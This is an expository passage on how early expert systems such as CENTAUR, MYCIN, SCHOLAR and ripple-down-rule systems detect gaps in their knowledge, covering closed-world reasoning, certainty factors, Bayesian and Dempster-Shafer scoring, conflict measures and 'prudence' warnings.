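A completeness check does not detect a rule that fires on the wrong case. To catch such an error, a program could compare its conclusion with everything it has learned about the case, including facts that the conclusion did not depend on. Aikins described a system that did this, CENTAUR, in *A Representation Scheme Using Both Frames and Rules*. CENTAUR interpreted lung function tests and was a new version of PUFF, an earlier system that used only rules.

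CENTAUR stored a prototype for each lung disease and one for normal lungs. Each prototype described a typical patient, with a range of plausible values for each test and a number from 0 to 5 for the test's importance. For obstructive airways disease, for example, any total lung capacity above 100 per cent of the predicted value was plausible. A prototype could also list values that suggested a measurement error. Any value that was neither plausible nor a listed error was a "surprise value".

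In the case that Aikins prints, a doctor has referred a patient with suspected asthma. The user first enters a standard set of test results. Two of them suggest trying the prototype for normal lungs and two suggest the one for obstructive disease, while the referral suggests asthma. CENTAUR then compares all the results with the normal and obstructive prototypes. Five results are surprise values for normal lungs, including a total lung capacity of 139 per cent. On a scale from -1000 to 1000, the score for normal lungs falls to -699, while obstructive disease scores 990. After two more questions the program confirms obstructive disease, and further comparisons narrow the diagnosis to severe disease of the asthmatic type.

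CENTAUR next marked each finding that a confirmed prototype could account for. If any findings were left over, it looked for a second disease that might explain them. If no prototype could account for a finding, it could report this, so that a technician could repeat the test or decide whether the case was worth pursuing.

MYCIN could leave a rule unused, but it did not go back over the patient's data to check which facts its diagnosis failed to explain. CENTAUR was better placed to do this because it collected a standard set of results before it settled on a disease, whereas a program that collects only the facts its rules need will have fewer left over.

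A leftover finding is still hard to interpret. The patient may have a disease for which there is no prototype, in which case the program has reached its limits. But the measurement may also be wrong, or the prototype's range may be too narrow. Aikins recognised this last possibility and let the user extend the range. CENTAUR also had to tolerate some mismatch between a patient and a prototype, because few patients are typical in every respect. Reducing this tolerance would produce more false alarms but fewer missed errors. Aikins's example does not help to judge this trade-off, because the patient had a disease that CENTAUR covered.

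The method also does not help when an unfamiliar condition produces familiar findings. A prototype for a failed starter motor would explain everything the driver of the electric car had reported.

### Asking the pilots

Rouse and Hammer (1991) proposed a method for finding gaps and errors in a knowledge base in *Assessing the impact of modeling limits on intelligent systems*. They began by distinguishing ten types of modelling limit, using "model" broadly to mean any rules, equations or networks a program uses to represent part of the world.

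Four of the types are faults in the model itself. Rouse and Hammer illustrate them with an aircraft's landing gear in their NASA report of the same title. The model may be incomplete. If it leaves out the circuit behind the gear light, for instance, a program may confidently conclude that the wheels are not locked when only a sensor in that circuit has failed. The model may be inaccurate, like a formula that ignores the gear's inertia but still gives a rough estimate. It may be incorrect, as when it treats the gear as a simple pendulum. Or it may be incompatible with its task. An account of how the gear exchanges potential and kinetic energy, for example, can be accurate but useless for controlling it.

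The other six types concern inputs and outputs. An input may take a value the designers did not expect, a relevant input may be missing, or the program may use an irrelevant one. The same three things can go wrong with outputs. A list of allowed answers guards against unexpected inputs, while the electric car is a case of a missing input. The case of McCarthy's cholera patient involved a missing output, among other problems, since MYCIN recommended antibiotics and the patient needed fluids.

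Rouse and Hammer regarded checks for missing and conflicting rules, such as those in CHECK, as necessary but not sufficient, because they compare a knowledge base only with itself. Ordinary tests compare it with the world, but they do so poorly because the people who design them are unlikely to include conditions they do not know about. Independent testers can reduce this problem, but probably not remove it.

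They tried their method on the Pilot's Associate, an experimental assistant for combat pilots. They examined the part that chose what to show on the cockpit displays. It interpreted the pilot's actions as steps in a plan, connected plans with goals, and looked up the information each plan required. An error in any of these links, such as identifying a plan that was not under way, could put the wrong information on the screen.

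The way the engineers had built this knowledge base made such errors easy to introduce. Experts first filled in paper forms that the engineers had designed. The engineers then had to change and rearrange the material considerably to make the program work, and they rarely asked the experts whether the changes were sound. Later, they often corrected the program directly without recording what the expert had said.

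Rouse and Hammer therefore went back to the pilots. They represented the knowledge base as a graph of linked concepts and questioned pilots about their goals, plans and the information they needed while they carried out realistic flying tasks. An investigator could then trace the answers through the graph to find links that were missing or wrong. The questions had to allow answers that the program's designers had not foreseen, or the pilots would only have confirmed what was already in the knowledge base. Rouse and Hammer concluded from the experiment that the method was useful.

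The remedy depends on the type of limit. An incomplete model needs more relationships, an inaccurate one may need only different numbers, an incompatible one needs restructuring, and an incorrect one needs replacing. People have to make these changes, mostly before the system goes into use. Rouse and Hammer would have preferred a system that detected and corrected its own faults during operation, but they judged this not yet feasible.

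## Can the reasoning itself show that a system does not know?

Even a system that cannot find its own faults may fail to derive an answer, or may derive one with a low score. Both results look like signs of ignorance, and producing them takes no extra work. A program that referred every such case to a person would be easy to write, but whether it would refer the right cases depends on what the failure or the low score means.

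### "No" and "I don't know"

A set of logical statements proves some other statements, disproves some and leaves the rest open. Many programs treat the open statements as false and answer "no" to whatever they cannot prove, a convention called the closed-world assumption. Reiter, in *On Closed World Data Bases*, contrasted it with the open-world assumption, under which a program gives only the answers it can prove, including "no".

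The closed-world assumption suits an airline timetable, because the airline lists every flight it has and nobody wants to store the flights that do not exist. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) gives a similar example, a catalogue of the rocks that astronauts brought back from the moon. If it lists no basalt, the answer to "Were there any basaltic rocks?" is "no". But a geography program that has no volcanoes stored for the United States ought to answer "I don't know" when asked whether the country has any.

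Reiter showed that the assumption can even produce contradictions. Suppose a knowledge base states that either the battery or the starter motor is faulty, and contains nothing else about them. The system cannot prove that the battery is faulty, so under the assumption the battery is not faulty. The same applies to the starter motor, and together the two conclusions contradict the original statement. This cannot happen in a Horn data base, where no statement leaves a choice between two positive facts.

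The three rules of the car system are of this safe kind, but answers that do not contradict each other can still be false. When the headlamps are dim, the program cannot derive that the battery has charge. Under the closed-world assumption it concludes that the battery has none, which is probably right. If the builder had also listed "the battery is flat" as a possible cause without writing a rule for it, the program would also conclude that the battery is not flat. It would not detect the conflict, because nothing in the knowledge base connects the two phrases.

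Collins and colleagues worked on SCHOLAR, a program that taught South American geography by conversation, and gave it a way to treat some sets as closed and others as open. Complete sets are rare in geography, so they marked only those. The set of Argentina's northern neighbours, Paraguay and Bolivia, was marked, so SCHOLAR could deny that Uruguay was one of them. The list of Chilean cities was unmarked, so a city's absence from it did not show that the city was outside Chile. These marks are metaknowledge about coverage, and their accuracy depends on the judgment of the person who adds them.

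Where there was no mark, SCHOLAR used a riskier rule, which Collins and colleagues had observed in people. If it found only one value, it assumed there were no others. It stored Spanish as the language of Uruguay, so it answered that Portuguese was not. People who use this rule sometimes go wrong. One person denied that Philadelphia was in New Jersey because it was in Pennsylvania. That assumes there is only one Philadelphia, but there is another in Mississippi.

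### "I would have heard of it"

When asked whether São Paulo was a port, SCHOLAR found nothing for or against and replied that it did not know. Collins and colleagues described how it could infer that São Paulo was probably not a port. It had several less important cities stored as ports, so it would probably have São Paulo stored as one too if that were true. They called this a lack-of-knowledge inference, the form of reasoning that Davis mentioned in connection with TEIRESIAS, and SCHOLAR had a working version. When it was asked about rubber in Guyana, its confidence in answering "no" increased with how much it had stored about Guyana's farm products and how important rubber was in its entries for Peru and Colombia.

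A little probability shows when the inference is sound. Let p be the probability that a fact is true before the program looks for it, and r the probability that the program would contain the fact if it were true. If the program stores no falsehoods, then after an unsuccessful search the probability that the fact is true is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose a statement has a prior probability p of being true, and a program that never proves false statements has a probability r of proving this one if it is true. With p at 0.5 and r at 0.95, the probability that the statement is true after a failed search is about 5 per cent, and "probably not" is a fair answer. With r at 0.2 it is 44 per cent, so the failed search is very weak evidence against the statement. The closed-world assumption is the limiting case where r is 1.

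The conclusion therefore depends on r, and people misjudge it too. When Collins and colleagues asked someone about oil in South America, he said there was not much outside Venezuela, apparently because he thought he would have known if there were. Other South American countries were making money from oil, though less than Venezuela.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested how strongly people rely on such reasoning. They gave 14 students short stories and asked them to rate how likely something was, from -5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had ever seen a robin. The average rating over all the stories was 1.26, but it fell to -0.78 when the story added that the person could not remember the thing in question. The fall was much larger for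 memorable things such as a robin (from 2.39 to -0.97) than for less memorable ones such as a wren (from 0.12 to -0.59). When the person could not remember, the average was -1.46 if they were an expert on the subject and -0.10 if they were a novice.

These ratings measure what the students believed about memory, not whether the belief is correct. But the conditions are sensible, since importance and expertise both raise r. In a second experiment, Gentner and Collins tested whether people judge expertise by the number of similar facts they can recall, and the results went against this idea. TEIRESIAS had judged MYCIN's strength on a subject in much the same way, by counting rules.

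The inference is harder to justify for an expert system than for a person. A well-read person picks up important facts without looking for them, whereas an expert system contains what its builders chose to put in. Any specialist in infections has heard of cholera, but MYCIN had no rules about treating it because of the subject its builders chose, so the importance of cholera did not raise r.

### Proving that something does not follow

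A program must establish that it does not know something before it can reason from that ignorance. A failed search is not enough, because the program may have stopped too soon. Perlis's *Autocircumscription* gave a method for proving that a statement does not follow from what a program has been told. The method adapts circumscription, McCarthy's earlier technique for drawing default conclusions, and works by finding an interpretation in which the program's facts are all true but the statement is false.

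Perlis uses an example that McCarthy had suggested, in which a program must determine whether Ronald Reagan is seated. It has these facts: Bill is seated, Sue is not, everyone is either seated or standing but not both, and Reagan is neither Bill nor Sue. Perlis replaces "seated" with "is Bill" and "standing" with "is anyone other than Bill". Every fact remains true on this reading, since Bill is Bill, Sue is not, and everyone is either Bill or someone else. But Reagan is not Bill, so on this reading he is not "seated". If the facts implied that Reagan was seated, he would be "seated" on every reading that makes them true. The program may therefore conclude that it does not know him to be seated. Reading "standing" as "is Sue" shows in the same way that it does not know him to be standing.

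In symbols, the rule is

A[Z] ∧ ¬W[Z, y] → ¬K W[P, y].

Here A is everything the program has been told, P stands for the original terms, Z for their replacements, and W is the statement in question about some object y. K means "I have concluded that". If the facts in A hold with the replacements but W does not, the program has not concluded W.

The method gives a better result than the closed-world assumption for the car with a silent engine and dim headlamps. The rules remain true whether "the starter motor has failed" is read as always true or always false, so the program can report that the state of the starter motor is an open question. It cannot do so for the electric car, because Rule 1 derives a failed starter motor.

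Perlis also applied the method to a puzzle from Robert Moore, who had asked how people know that they have no elder brother they have never heard of. The program is told that Carl is a friend, and that if Carl were its brother, it would know. Both facts are consistent with nobody being its brother, so the program finds that it does not know Carl to be its brother, and concludes that he is not. This is a lack-of-knowledge inference with r set to 1. Perlis's version separates finding that the program does not know from concluding "no", and only the second step needs the extra assumption. Reiter's contradiction reappears at that step. If a program is told that P or Q is true, and also that it would know each of them if it were true, it finds that it knows neither and concludes that both are false. The error comes from the assumptions about what it would know, since the program was right that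 it knew neither.

Suppose a program has been told that whatever it does not know about the programming language LISP, Bill does not know either. If the program proves that it does not know something about LISP, it can infer that asking Bill would not help. To refer a case to a doctor, McCarthy's advanced MYCIN would have needed the opposite kind of fact, that the doctor knows more than it does.

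### When to stop looking

No method can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, the standard language for statements about "all" and "some" objects, whether it follows from a program's facts. A program that generates proofs one after another will eventually find a proof if the statement follows, but may search for ever if it does not. One can write axioms that describe, step by step, how a given computer program runs, so that "the program stops" follows from them exactly when it does stop. A general test for what does not follow would therefore reveal whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Perlis's method can still show in many cases that a statement does not follow, but a person or program has to find the alternative reading, and there is no guarantee of finding one.

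The problem disappears in a more restricted language such as propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but has no "all" or "some". With 20 statements, a program can check all 1,048,576 combinations of true and false to see whether the conclusion holds in every one that fits the facts. In *Circumscriptive Ignorance*, Konolige (1982) extended a language of this sort to express what someone knows. He applied it to the puzzle of the wise men, each of whom has to work out the colour of the spot on his own forehead from the others' failure to work out theirs. The solution depends on proving that the others do not know. Perlis pointed out that guaranteeing an answer required a rather limited language.

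MYCIN had a finite set of rules and mostly fixed lists of values, so its search always ended, and undecidability did not stop it from determining that no rule applied. Undecidability is a more serious obstacle for programs with the general knowledge that McCarthy and Lenat wanted, because those programs would need a richer language.

A search that is certain to end may still take too long. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) addresses this by grading beliefs by the effort needed to reach them. Suppose a program is told that the battery or the starter motor is faulty, and that if either is faulty the car needs a mechanic. At level 0, where the logic does not allow reasoning by cases, the program cannot conclude that the car needs a mechanic. At level 1 it can suppose first that the battery is faulty and then that it is not, and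 the conclusion follows both times. "I do not know" is replaced by "I have not found out with this much effort", which a program can always check. This is a weaker statement, and a program that referred a case because of it might have solved the problem with one more step.

*On Recognizing Ignorance* (Greene, 1988), which Greene had presented at a 1986 conference on AI for space applications, surveyed the methods that knowledge engineers used to give expert systems knowledge of their limitations. It used computability theory to analyse the general problem and judge particular solutions. Greene's ideal system would quickly recognise a problem as beyond it and defer to another expert, perhaps a human. Trying every rule is about the slowest way for a system to discover that none will help, and speed matters in air traffic control and crewed spaceflight, two of the uses Greene had in mind.

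### Ten weak hints

Most medical rules do not prove their conclusions, so in practice a program seldom ends with a plain failure. It ends with scores. MYCIN's rules each had a certainty factor, and when a rule fired, the interpreter multiplied this by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the combined factor was

a + b(1 − a).

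Each new piece of evidence closes a fraction of the remaining distance to 1. Two rules at 0.4 give 0.64, three give 0.784, five give 0.922 and ten give 0.994, although each rule provides only modest evidence. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 MYCIN book, the total converges rapidly to 1 however small the separate factors are.

This would be reasonable if the ten hints were independent. But if they all come from one finding, the program counts it ten times. Nothing in MYCIN prevented this, so its builders tried to do so by hand, for instance by putting related evidence into a single rule. But they also wanted overlapping rules to protect against gaps. *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that this redundancy conflicts with the independence the arithmetic assumes.

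The result could also depend on how the knowledge was written down. An expert might believe that any of three signs suggests a disease with strength 0.4. A patient with all three signs scores 0.4 if this is written as one rule with "or" between the signs, but 0.784 if it is written as three rules, the form MYCIN's builders encouraged.

A low score is also hard to interpret. MYCIN treated a condition as true only if its certainty was above 0.2. The builders added this threshold so that the program would ask fewer questions and would not treat a sick patient for almost every disease on its list, rather than to detect insufficient knowledge. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the value arbitrary. Two rules that each support a condition at 0.1 give a combined certainty of 0.19, just below the threshold, and a third such rule raises it to 0.271.

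A score of 0 is ambiguous. It may mean that no rule has fired, so the program has no evidence, or that evidence of 0.5 in favour and 0.5 against have cancelled out, leaving a conflict that a specialist might be able to resolve. Even the factor on a single rule could mean different things. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that 0.2 might stand for a weak but well-established link, or for a link that whoever wrote the rule was not sure about. Some factors also included the danger of a disease. The builders gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

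Whether a hypothesis passed MYCIN's threshold could depend on the formula used to combine the evidence. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, below the threshold. The team considered this wrong and changed the formula in about 1977. With the new formula, the same evidence gives more than 0.99.

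The MYCIN team argued that none of this did much harm to MYCIN. The program did not need a precise ranking, because it recommended drugs to cover a group of the most likely causes of the infection, and its advice hardly changed when the team made the factors coarser. This is a good defence of the advice, but it does not make the score a measure of how well the rules cover a patient. For that, the score's absolute size would have to mean something. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, by Heckerman, later proved that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them. By then the method had spread well beyond infectious diseases. Heckerman's later survey, *The Certainty Factor Model*, describes it as the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

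### Ninety-one per cent of very little

Replacing certainty factors with proper probabilities removes the inconsistency but leaves a similar trap. Suppose a program's list contains only diseases A and B, which are equally common. A patient has a finding that occurs in one in 1,000 people with A and one in 10,000 people with B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.91.

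The program reports A with 91 per cent confidence. Yet very few people with A have this finding, and a physician would suspect something else. The calculation is correct assuming the patient has A or B. It compares the two explanations with each other, and after the division the result no longer shows how poorly both of them fit the finding.

The lost information is in the denominator, 0.00055, which is the probability of the finding under everything on the list. A program could print it, but a low value is not alarming without something to compare it with. If 20 independent yes-or-no findings are each as likely as not, every possible combination of findings has a probability of less than one in a million, including that of the most ordinary patient.

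One remedy is to add a category for "other disease". Suppose this category has a prior probability of 1 per cent and the finding occurs in 5 per cent of its patients.

| | Probability before | Probability of the finding | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.000495 | 47% |
| Disease B | 0.495 | 0.0001 | 0.0000495 | 5% |
| Other disease | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 48% |

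The program now has good reason to refer the patient. But the 5 per cent is a figure for diseases that nobody has specified. If it were 0.5 per cent, "other" would end with 8 per cent and A with 83 per cent, and the program would probably diagnose A. Hospital records might supply a figure for diseases that are known but missing from the program. The builder has to guess the figure for the others.

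### Mass for ignorance

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that lets a program leave part of its belief uncommitted. Each piece of evidence distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of hypotheses, and any mass it does not assign to a smaller set stays on the full list. Suppose the possible causes of the car's fault are the battery, starter motor and immobiliser, and bright headlamps put a mass of 0.6 on "starter motor or immobiliser". The remaining 0.4 stays on all three. The program then has no belief in a flat battery but has not ruled one out. It also does not have to divide the 0.6 between the other two causes, as a probability calculation would, when the headlamps give no reason to prefer either.

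This distinguishes the two cases in which MYCIN gives a hypothesis a score of zero. With no evidence, all the mass is on the whole list. With evidence of 0.5 for the hypothesis and 0.5 against it, the theory's rule of combination leaves a third of the mass for it, a third against it and a third uncommitted. A program could ask for more data in the first case and refer the second to a specialist.

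The theory does not prevent the rapid convergence, however. As in MYCIN, ten pieces of evidence that each put 0.4 on the same hypothesis combine to 0.994, and the theory too requires them to be independent. It can also take a lot of computation, because a list of 120 organisms has about 10³⁶ subsets that might receive mass. The MYCIN team analysed the theory with interest but did not build it into the program.

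The uncommitted mass means "one of these, but I cannot tell which", and an electric car is not one of these. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the standard rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest. In Lotfi Zadeh's well-known example, one doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The rule gives a brain tumour a belief of 1, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. It discards 0.9999 of the combined mass, much as Bayes' rule divided away the poor fit of diseases A and B. Philippe Smets later proposed keeping the discarded mass as a possible sign that the answer is not on the list.

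### Findings that do not belong together

Finn Jensen and colleagues proposed a measure in 1990 that looks for this kind of contradiction among the findings themselves. They worked with Bayesian networks, which represent the influences between diseases and findings as a graph with probabilities attached. For two findings x and y, their conflict measure is

log [P(x)P(y) / P(x, y)].

The top of the fraction is the probability that the two findings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the probability the network gives for them occurring together. Findings with a common cause tend to occur together, so in an ordinary case the bottom is larger and the logarithm is negative. A positive value means the network gives the combination a lower probability than it would have if the findings were unrelated.

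The man with the culture from amniotic fluid is a good test case. Suppose half of all patients are male and one culture in 1,000 comes from amniotic fluid. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together with a probability of 0.0005. Allowing for typing errors, the network might assign the combination a probability of 0.0000001. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 5,000, and its base-10 logarithm is 3.7. For a woman with the same culture, the logarithm is about -0.3. Unlike MYCIN, the network needs no constraint written for this particular pair, although someone must still specify how sex and amniotic fluid are related.

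The measure compares findings with one another, so it is uninformative when there is only one finding. The fraction is then P(x)/P(x), and its logarithm is always 0. The measure would have given no warning about the patient with the 91 per cent diagnosis.

Rare but genuine conditions can also trigger the warning. Suppose that, among petrol cars that will not start, half have a silent engine, half have bright headlamps and only a tenth have both, because silence usually comes from a flat battery. A car with both has a conflict of log(0.25/0.1), or 0.4. To catch such false alarms, Jensen and colleagues checked whether a hypothesis on the list accounts for the conflict. If the findings raise the probability of a failed starter motor from 0.1 to 0.9, the logarithm of that ninefold increase is 0.95. This exceeds 0.4, so the program can treat the conflict as explained and withdraw the warning.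 The driver of the electric car gives the same two answers, so the program withdraws the warning for that car too.

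## Can a system notice that a case is unlike those it has handled?

None of the checks described so far flags the electric car. But suppose the garage also records the make, age and engine type of every car, although no rule uses them. If all 50 cars that the program has diagnosed with a failed starter motor had petrol engines, it can detect that the first electric car with the same symptoms is different. It doesn't need a rule about electric cars to do this, as long as the engine type has been recorded.

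Compton and colleagues developed this idea for medical laboratories, where a patient's record usually contains more information than any one rule needs. They used "prudence" to mean that a system warns its user whenever a case is unusual in some way. The method relies on ripple-down rules, a way of building a knowledge base that makes it easy to identify which earlier cases a new one should resemble.

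### Corrections attached to mistakes

Ripple-down rules grew out of trouble with Garvan-ES1, an expert system that added comments to thyroid test reports. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, reports that the system had reached about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and had become difficult to maintain. In an ordinary knowledge base, a small change to one rule can alter the effect of many others. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, the people maintaining the system also came to believe that experts justify a conclusion in terms that fit the particular case, rather than explaining how they reached it.

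With this method, the expert therefore supplies knowledge only when the system has made a mistake. The expert gives the right answer, and the program adds a new rule at the point where the reasoning went wrong, leaving the old rules unchanged. The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it, the "cornerstone case". To help the expert write the new rule, the program lists the differences between the new case and the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong answer. The expert picks one or more of these differences as conditions, so the new rule cannot apply to the old cornerstone case.

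Gaines and Compton print part of a real set of thyroid rules, in which each rule has the number of the case that prompted it. The rules refer to three blood measurements: TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, T3, a hormone the thyroid produces, and FTI, an index of another such hormone. Three of the rules are enough here:

- Rule 0: in every case, diagnosis 0 (no thyroid disorder).
- Rule 2, an exception to Rule 0: IF T3 is low AND FTI is low, THEN diagnosis 32.
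- Rule 25, an exception to Rule 2: IF TSH is high, THEN diagnosis 11.

The patient in case 41 has low T3, low FTI and high TSH. Rule 0 holds, so the program tries that rule's exceptions and finds that Rule 2 and then Rule 25 hold. Rule 25 has no exceptions yet, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert says it should be 15. The program compares case 41 with case 25, and one of the differences is that patient 41 is listed as sick and patient 25 is not. The expert chooses that difference, and the program adds Rule 41 as an exception to Rule 25, giving diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick. Patient 25 still gets diagnosis 11, and the new rule doesn't affect patients who never reach Rule 25.

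The group needed about 550 simpler rules to rebuild Garvan-ES1 in this way, and could add ten an hour, up from about two a day. PEIRS, a larger pathology system, grew by the same method while in routine use.

Somebody has to find the mistakes, so the expert must check every answer. Dazeley, in *An Expert System Methodology for SMEs and NPOs*, points out that this defeats the purpose of an expert system, which is to manage when the expert is unavailable. Prudence is an attempt to have the program pick out the answers that need checking.

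### A warning for every new value

For each path through the rules, a prudent system records the values that have occurred for every attribute, including attributes that no rule mentions. For numbers it records only the lowest and highest. If a case contains a value outside the record for its path, the program still gives its conclusion, but with a warning. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program adds the new value to the record. If the expert corrects it, the new rule starts its own record with that case. The builders must first remove attributes such as patient numbers, which differ in every case and would always trigger a warning.

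In the thyroid rules, for example, only case 25 had followed the path to Rule 25 before the correction, so the list of values for "sick" contained only "false". Case 41 has the value "true", so the program warns the expert, who finds the mistake.

Suppose the next patient is a man who is not sick and has the same three blood results. Rule 25 gives diagnosis 11. Patient 25 was a woman whose record has "true" for "ovulatory", so both "male" and "false" are new, and the program issues another warning. If the expert decides that diagnosis 11 is right, the warning was a false alarm, and the program adds both values to the lists.

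In the next record, the patient is male and ovulatory, presumably because of a typing error. There is no warning, because each value is now on its list. The pregnant man in the builders' story could get through in the same way once the path had handled one man and one pregnant woman.

### The thyroid experiment

Compton and colleagues tested prudence on their 21,822 thyroid cases, each belonging to one of 60 classes. No specialist could be expected to review that many, so they used a simulated expert. A machine-learning program first derived a set of rules from the data. Whenever the system under construction gave a wrong answer, the simulated expert supplied the right one and chose conditions that appeared both in those rules and in the list of differences. The system began with an empty knowledge base, and they repeated the run with the cases in four different random orders.

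The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched the conclusion of Garvan-ES1, an older expert system. It therefore measured how well the warnings predicted disagreement with Garvan-ES1. If both systems made the same mistake about a patient, the new system's answer counted as correct. This is good enough for comparing ways of issuing warnings, but it does not show how many patients would have been misdiagnosed.

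In one version, the simulated expert corrected every error, with or without a warning, and the system warned about 92 per cent of the errors. In the other version, which is closer to how people would use such a system, the expert corrected only errors that came with a warning, and the figure fell to 86 per cent. Further tests used a chess endgame with 3,196 positions and tic-tac-toe with 958.

| Cases | One list of values for each | Errors corrected | Missed errors, as a share of errors | Missed errors, as a share of all cases |
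|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | Rule path | All | 8% | 0.2% |
| Thyroid | Rule path | Only those with a warning | 14% | 0.4% |
| Thyroid | Conclusion | All | 52% | 1.4% |
| Chess | Rule path | All | 19% | 0.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | Rule path | All | 28% | 1.5% |

False alarms occurred in about 15 per cent of thyroid cases, 7 per cent of chess positions and 14 per cent of tic-tac-toe positions.

Compton and colleagues called the thyroid results "extraordinarily good". The value of a single warning depends on how common errors are. When the expert corrected only errors with a warning, 28 in every 1,000 answers were wrong. The system flagged 24 of these and raised about 150 false alarms, so only about one in seven of its 174 or so warnings was justified. The warnings are still useful, since checking 174 cases at random would find about five errors. Among the 826 cases without a warning, about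 four answers were wrong, or one in 200.

The paper puts this more favourably, stating that checking only 17 to 18 per cent of cases gives a reliability of 99.8 per cent. That figure matches the version in which the expert corrected every error, including those without a warning. Someone who checked only the cases with warnings would get 99.6 per cent, with twice as many undetected errors.

Whether it is worth checking only the warnings depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose checking a case costs 1 and an undetected error costs *m*. For 1,000 cases, checking everything costs 1,000, checking nothing costs 28*m*, and checking only the warnings costs 174 + 4*m*. Checking only the warnings is cheapest if *m* is between about 7 and 200, assuming that the checker never overlooks an error and that the rates stay the same. The cost of a slightly misleading comment on a laboratory report may well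 fall in that range, but a fatal mistake would cost more, so somebody should go on checking every case where one is possible.

### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Compton and colleagues examined by hand the 47 thyroid errors the system had missed when the expert corrected everything. Nearly all the patients had almost normal results. One slightly abnormal measurement does not change a conclusion of "normal", but several together may. If the path for normal patients has already handled one patient with slightly raised TSH, another with slightly low T3 and a third with slightly low FTI, then a patient with all three abnormalities has no value that is new to the path, and the system gives no warning.

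When the expert corrected only errors that came with a warning, about half the missed errors had another cause. Errors without a warning led to no new rule, so the system could keep making them.

Combinations also explain the weaker results in the games. Each of the nine attributes in tic-tac-toe is a square that may hold a cross, a nought or nothing, and a cross in one corner matters only in relation to the other squares. Once all three possibilities for a square have occurred on a path, that square can never trigger a warning there again. Compton and colleagues admitted that the games were probably poor domains.

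The worst result came from keeping one list for each conclusion instead of one for each path. Several paths may lead to the same diagnosis, and a value that is very unusual on one may be common on another. Pooling the lists hides this difference, and the share of missed thyroid errors rose from 8 to 52 per cent. Compton and colleagues concluded that such lists would not be particularly useful in conventional expert systems. In those systems, as in MYCIN, rules use the conclusions of other rules, so cases that reach a rule by quite different routes would share a list. Editing the rules could also change a case's route, and the old lists would no longer apply.

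One remedy is to record pairs of values. A table for sex and "ovulatory" would have an empty cell for ovulatory men, and the first such case would trigger a warning. With 32 attributes, each path would need 496 of these tables. Compton and colleagues thought that pairs would probably be enough for pathology, because the average rule in PEIRS had only one or two conditions, while tic-tac-toe would need triples. They also considered storing every complete pattern of values that had followed a path. They had not tried either method, but they expected both to raise more false alarms, because it takes far longer to see every pair of values than every single value.

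### Cancelling the silly warnings

False alarms were already the main problem in an earlier study, in which a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The system warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 per cent of cases. In *Prudent Expert-Systems with Credentials*, Edwards and colleagues (1995) report a false-alarm rate of 47 per cent for a knowledge base built from 1,610 cases. They argued that nobody needed to check the 53 per cent of cases without a warning, because the system had missed no errors, and they expected that share to grow as the lists filled up.

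Compton and colleagues attributed the perfect detection to the human expert, whose rules were more sensible than those of the simulated one. That may be right, but the studies differed in other ways. The data for the earlier study came from a larger pathology service and included many more attributes unrelated to the thyroid. More attributes mean more chances for something to be new, which produces more false alarms but also makes errors more likely to come with a warning. The earlier study was also much smaller, so the lists had less time to fill.

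The expert said that most of the false alarms were obviously unnecessary and that rules to prevent them would have been easy to write. For example, a high TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, and a higher TSH means a more severe condition, so a record TSH is no reason to doubt the system's diagnosis of an underactive thyroid. Compton and colleagues therefore proposed a second knowledge base, also made of ripple-down rules, that would receive each case with its warnings and cancel the unnecessary ones.

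The second knowledge base might make mistakes of its own, so each cancelling rule would also have lists of the values it had seen. If a case contained a value new to the rule, the system would restore the original warning and the expert would look at the case. If the warning was unnecessary, the program would add the new value to the rule's lists. If it was justified, the expert would correct the first knowledge base. Because the expert would judge each restored warning, the proposal avoids an endless series of knowledge bases, each checking the one before. Compton and colleagues had not tested the second set of lists and did not know whether it would be useful in practice.

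Cancelling warnings can also let errors through. Richards reports that the early work needed filters to stop the program from checking certain attributes, such as "ovulatory" when the patient is male. That filter would have prevented half of the false alarm about the man in the example above. It would also prevent a warning when a man's record says "true" for "ovulatory", even though somebody ought to check that record.

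The group also tried giving users a simpler kind of information, called credentials, which recorded how many cases each rule had handled and how often an expert had corrected it. A user could then distinguish a rule with thousands of cases and no corrections from one that had just come into use. Like the lists, these counts are metaknowledge that the system collects as it works, but they do not show whether the present case is unusual.

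### Neural networks and better statistics

Dazeley later judged the early prudence systems only marginally effective because they raised far too many false alarms. Researchers tried to improve on them in two lines of work.

Prayote and Compton still compared values but replaced the simple lists with statistics that estimate whether a new value is really out of place. On a path that has handled only three cases, most new values mean little, so the statistics had to work with very small samples. The two researchers applied the same technique to computer network traffic, where a new pattern may signal an attack. In *Knowledge based anomaly detection*, Prayote reports cutting false positives to about 5 per cent. Later papers call this method Ripple Down Models (RDM).

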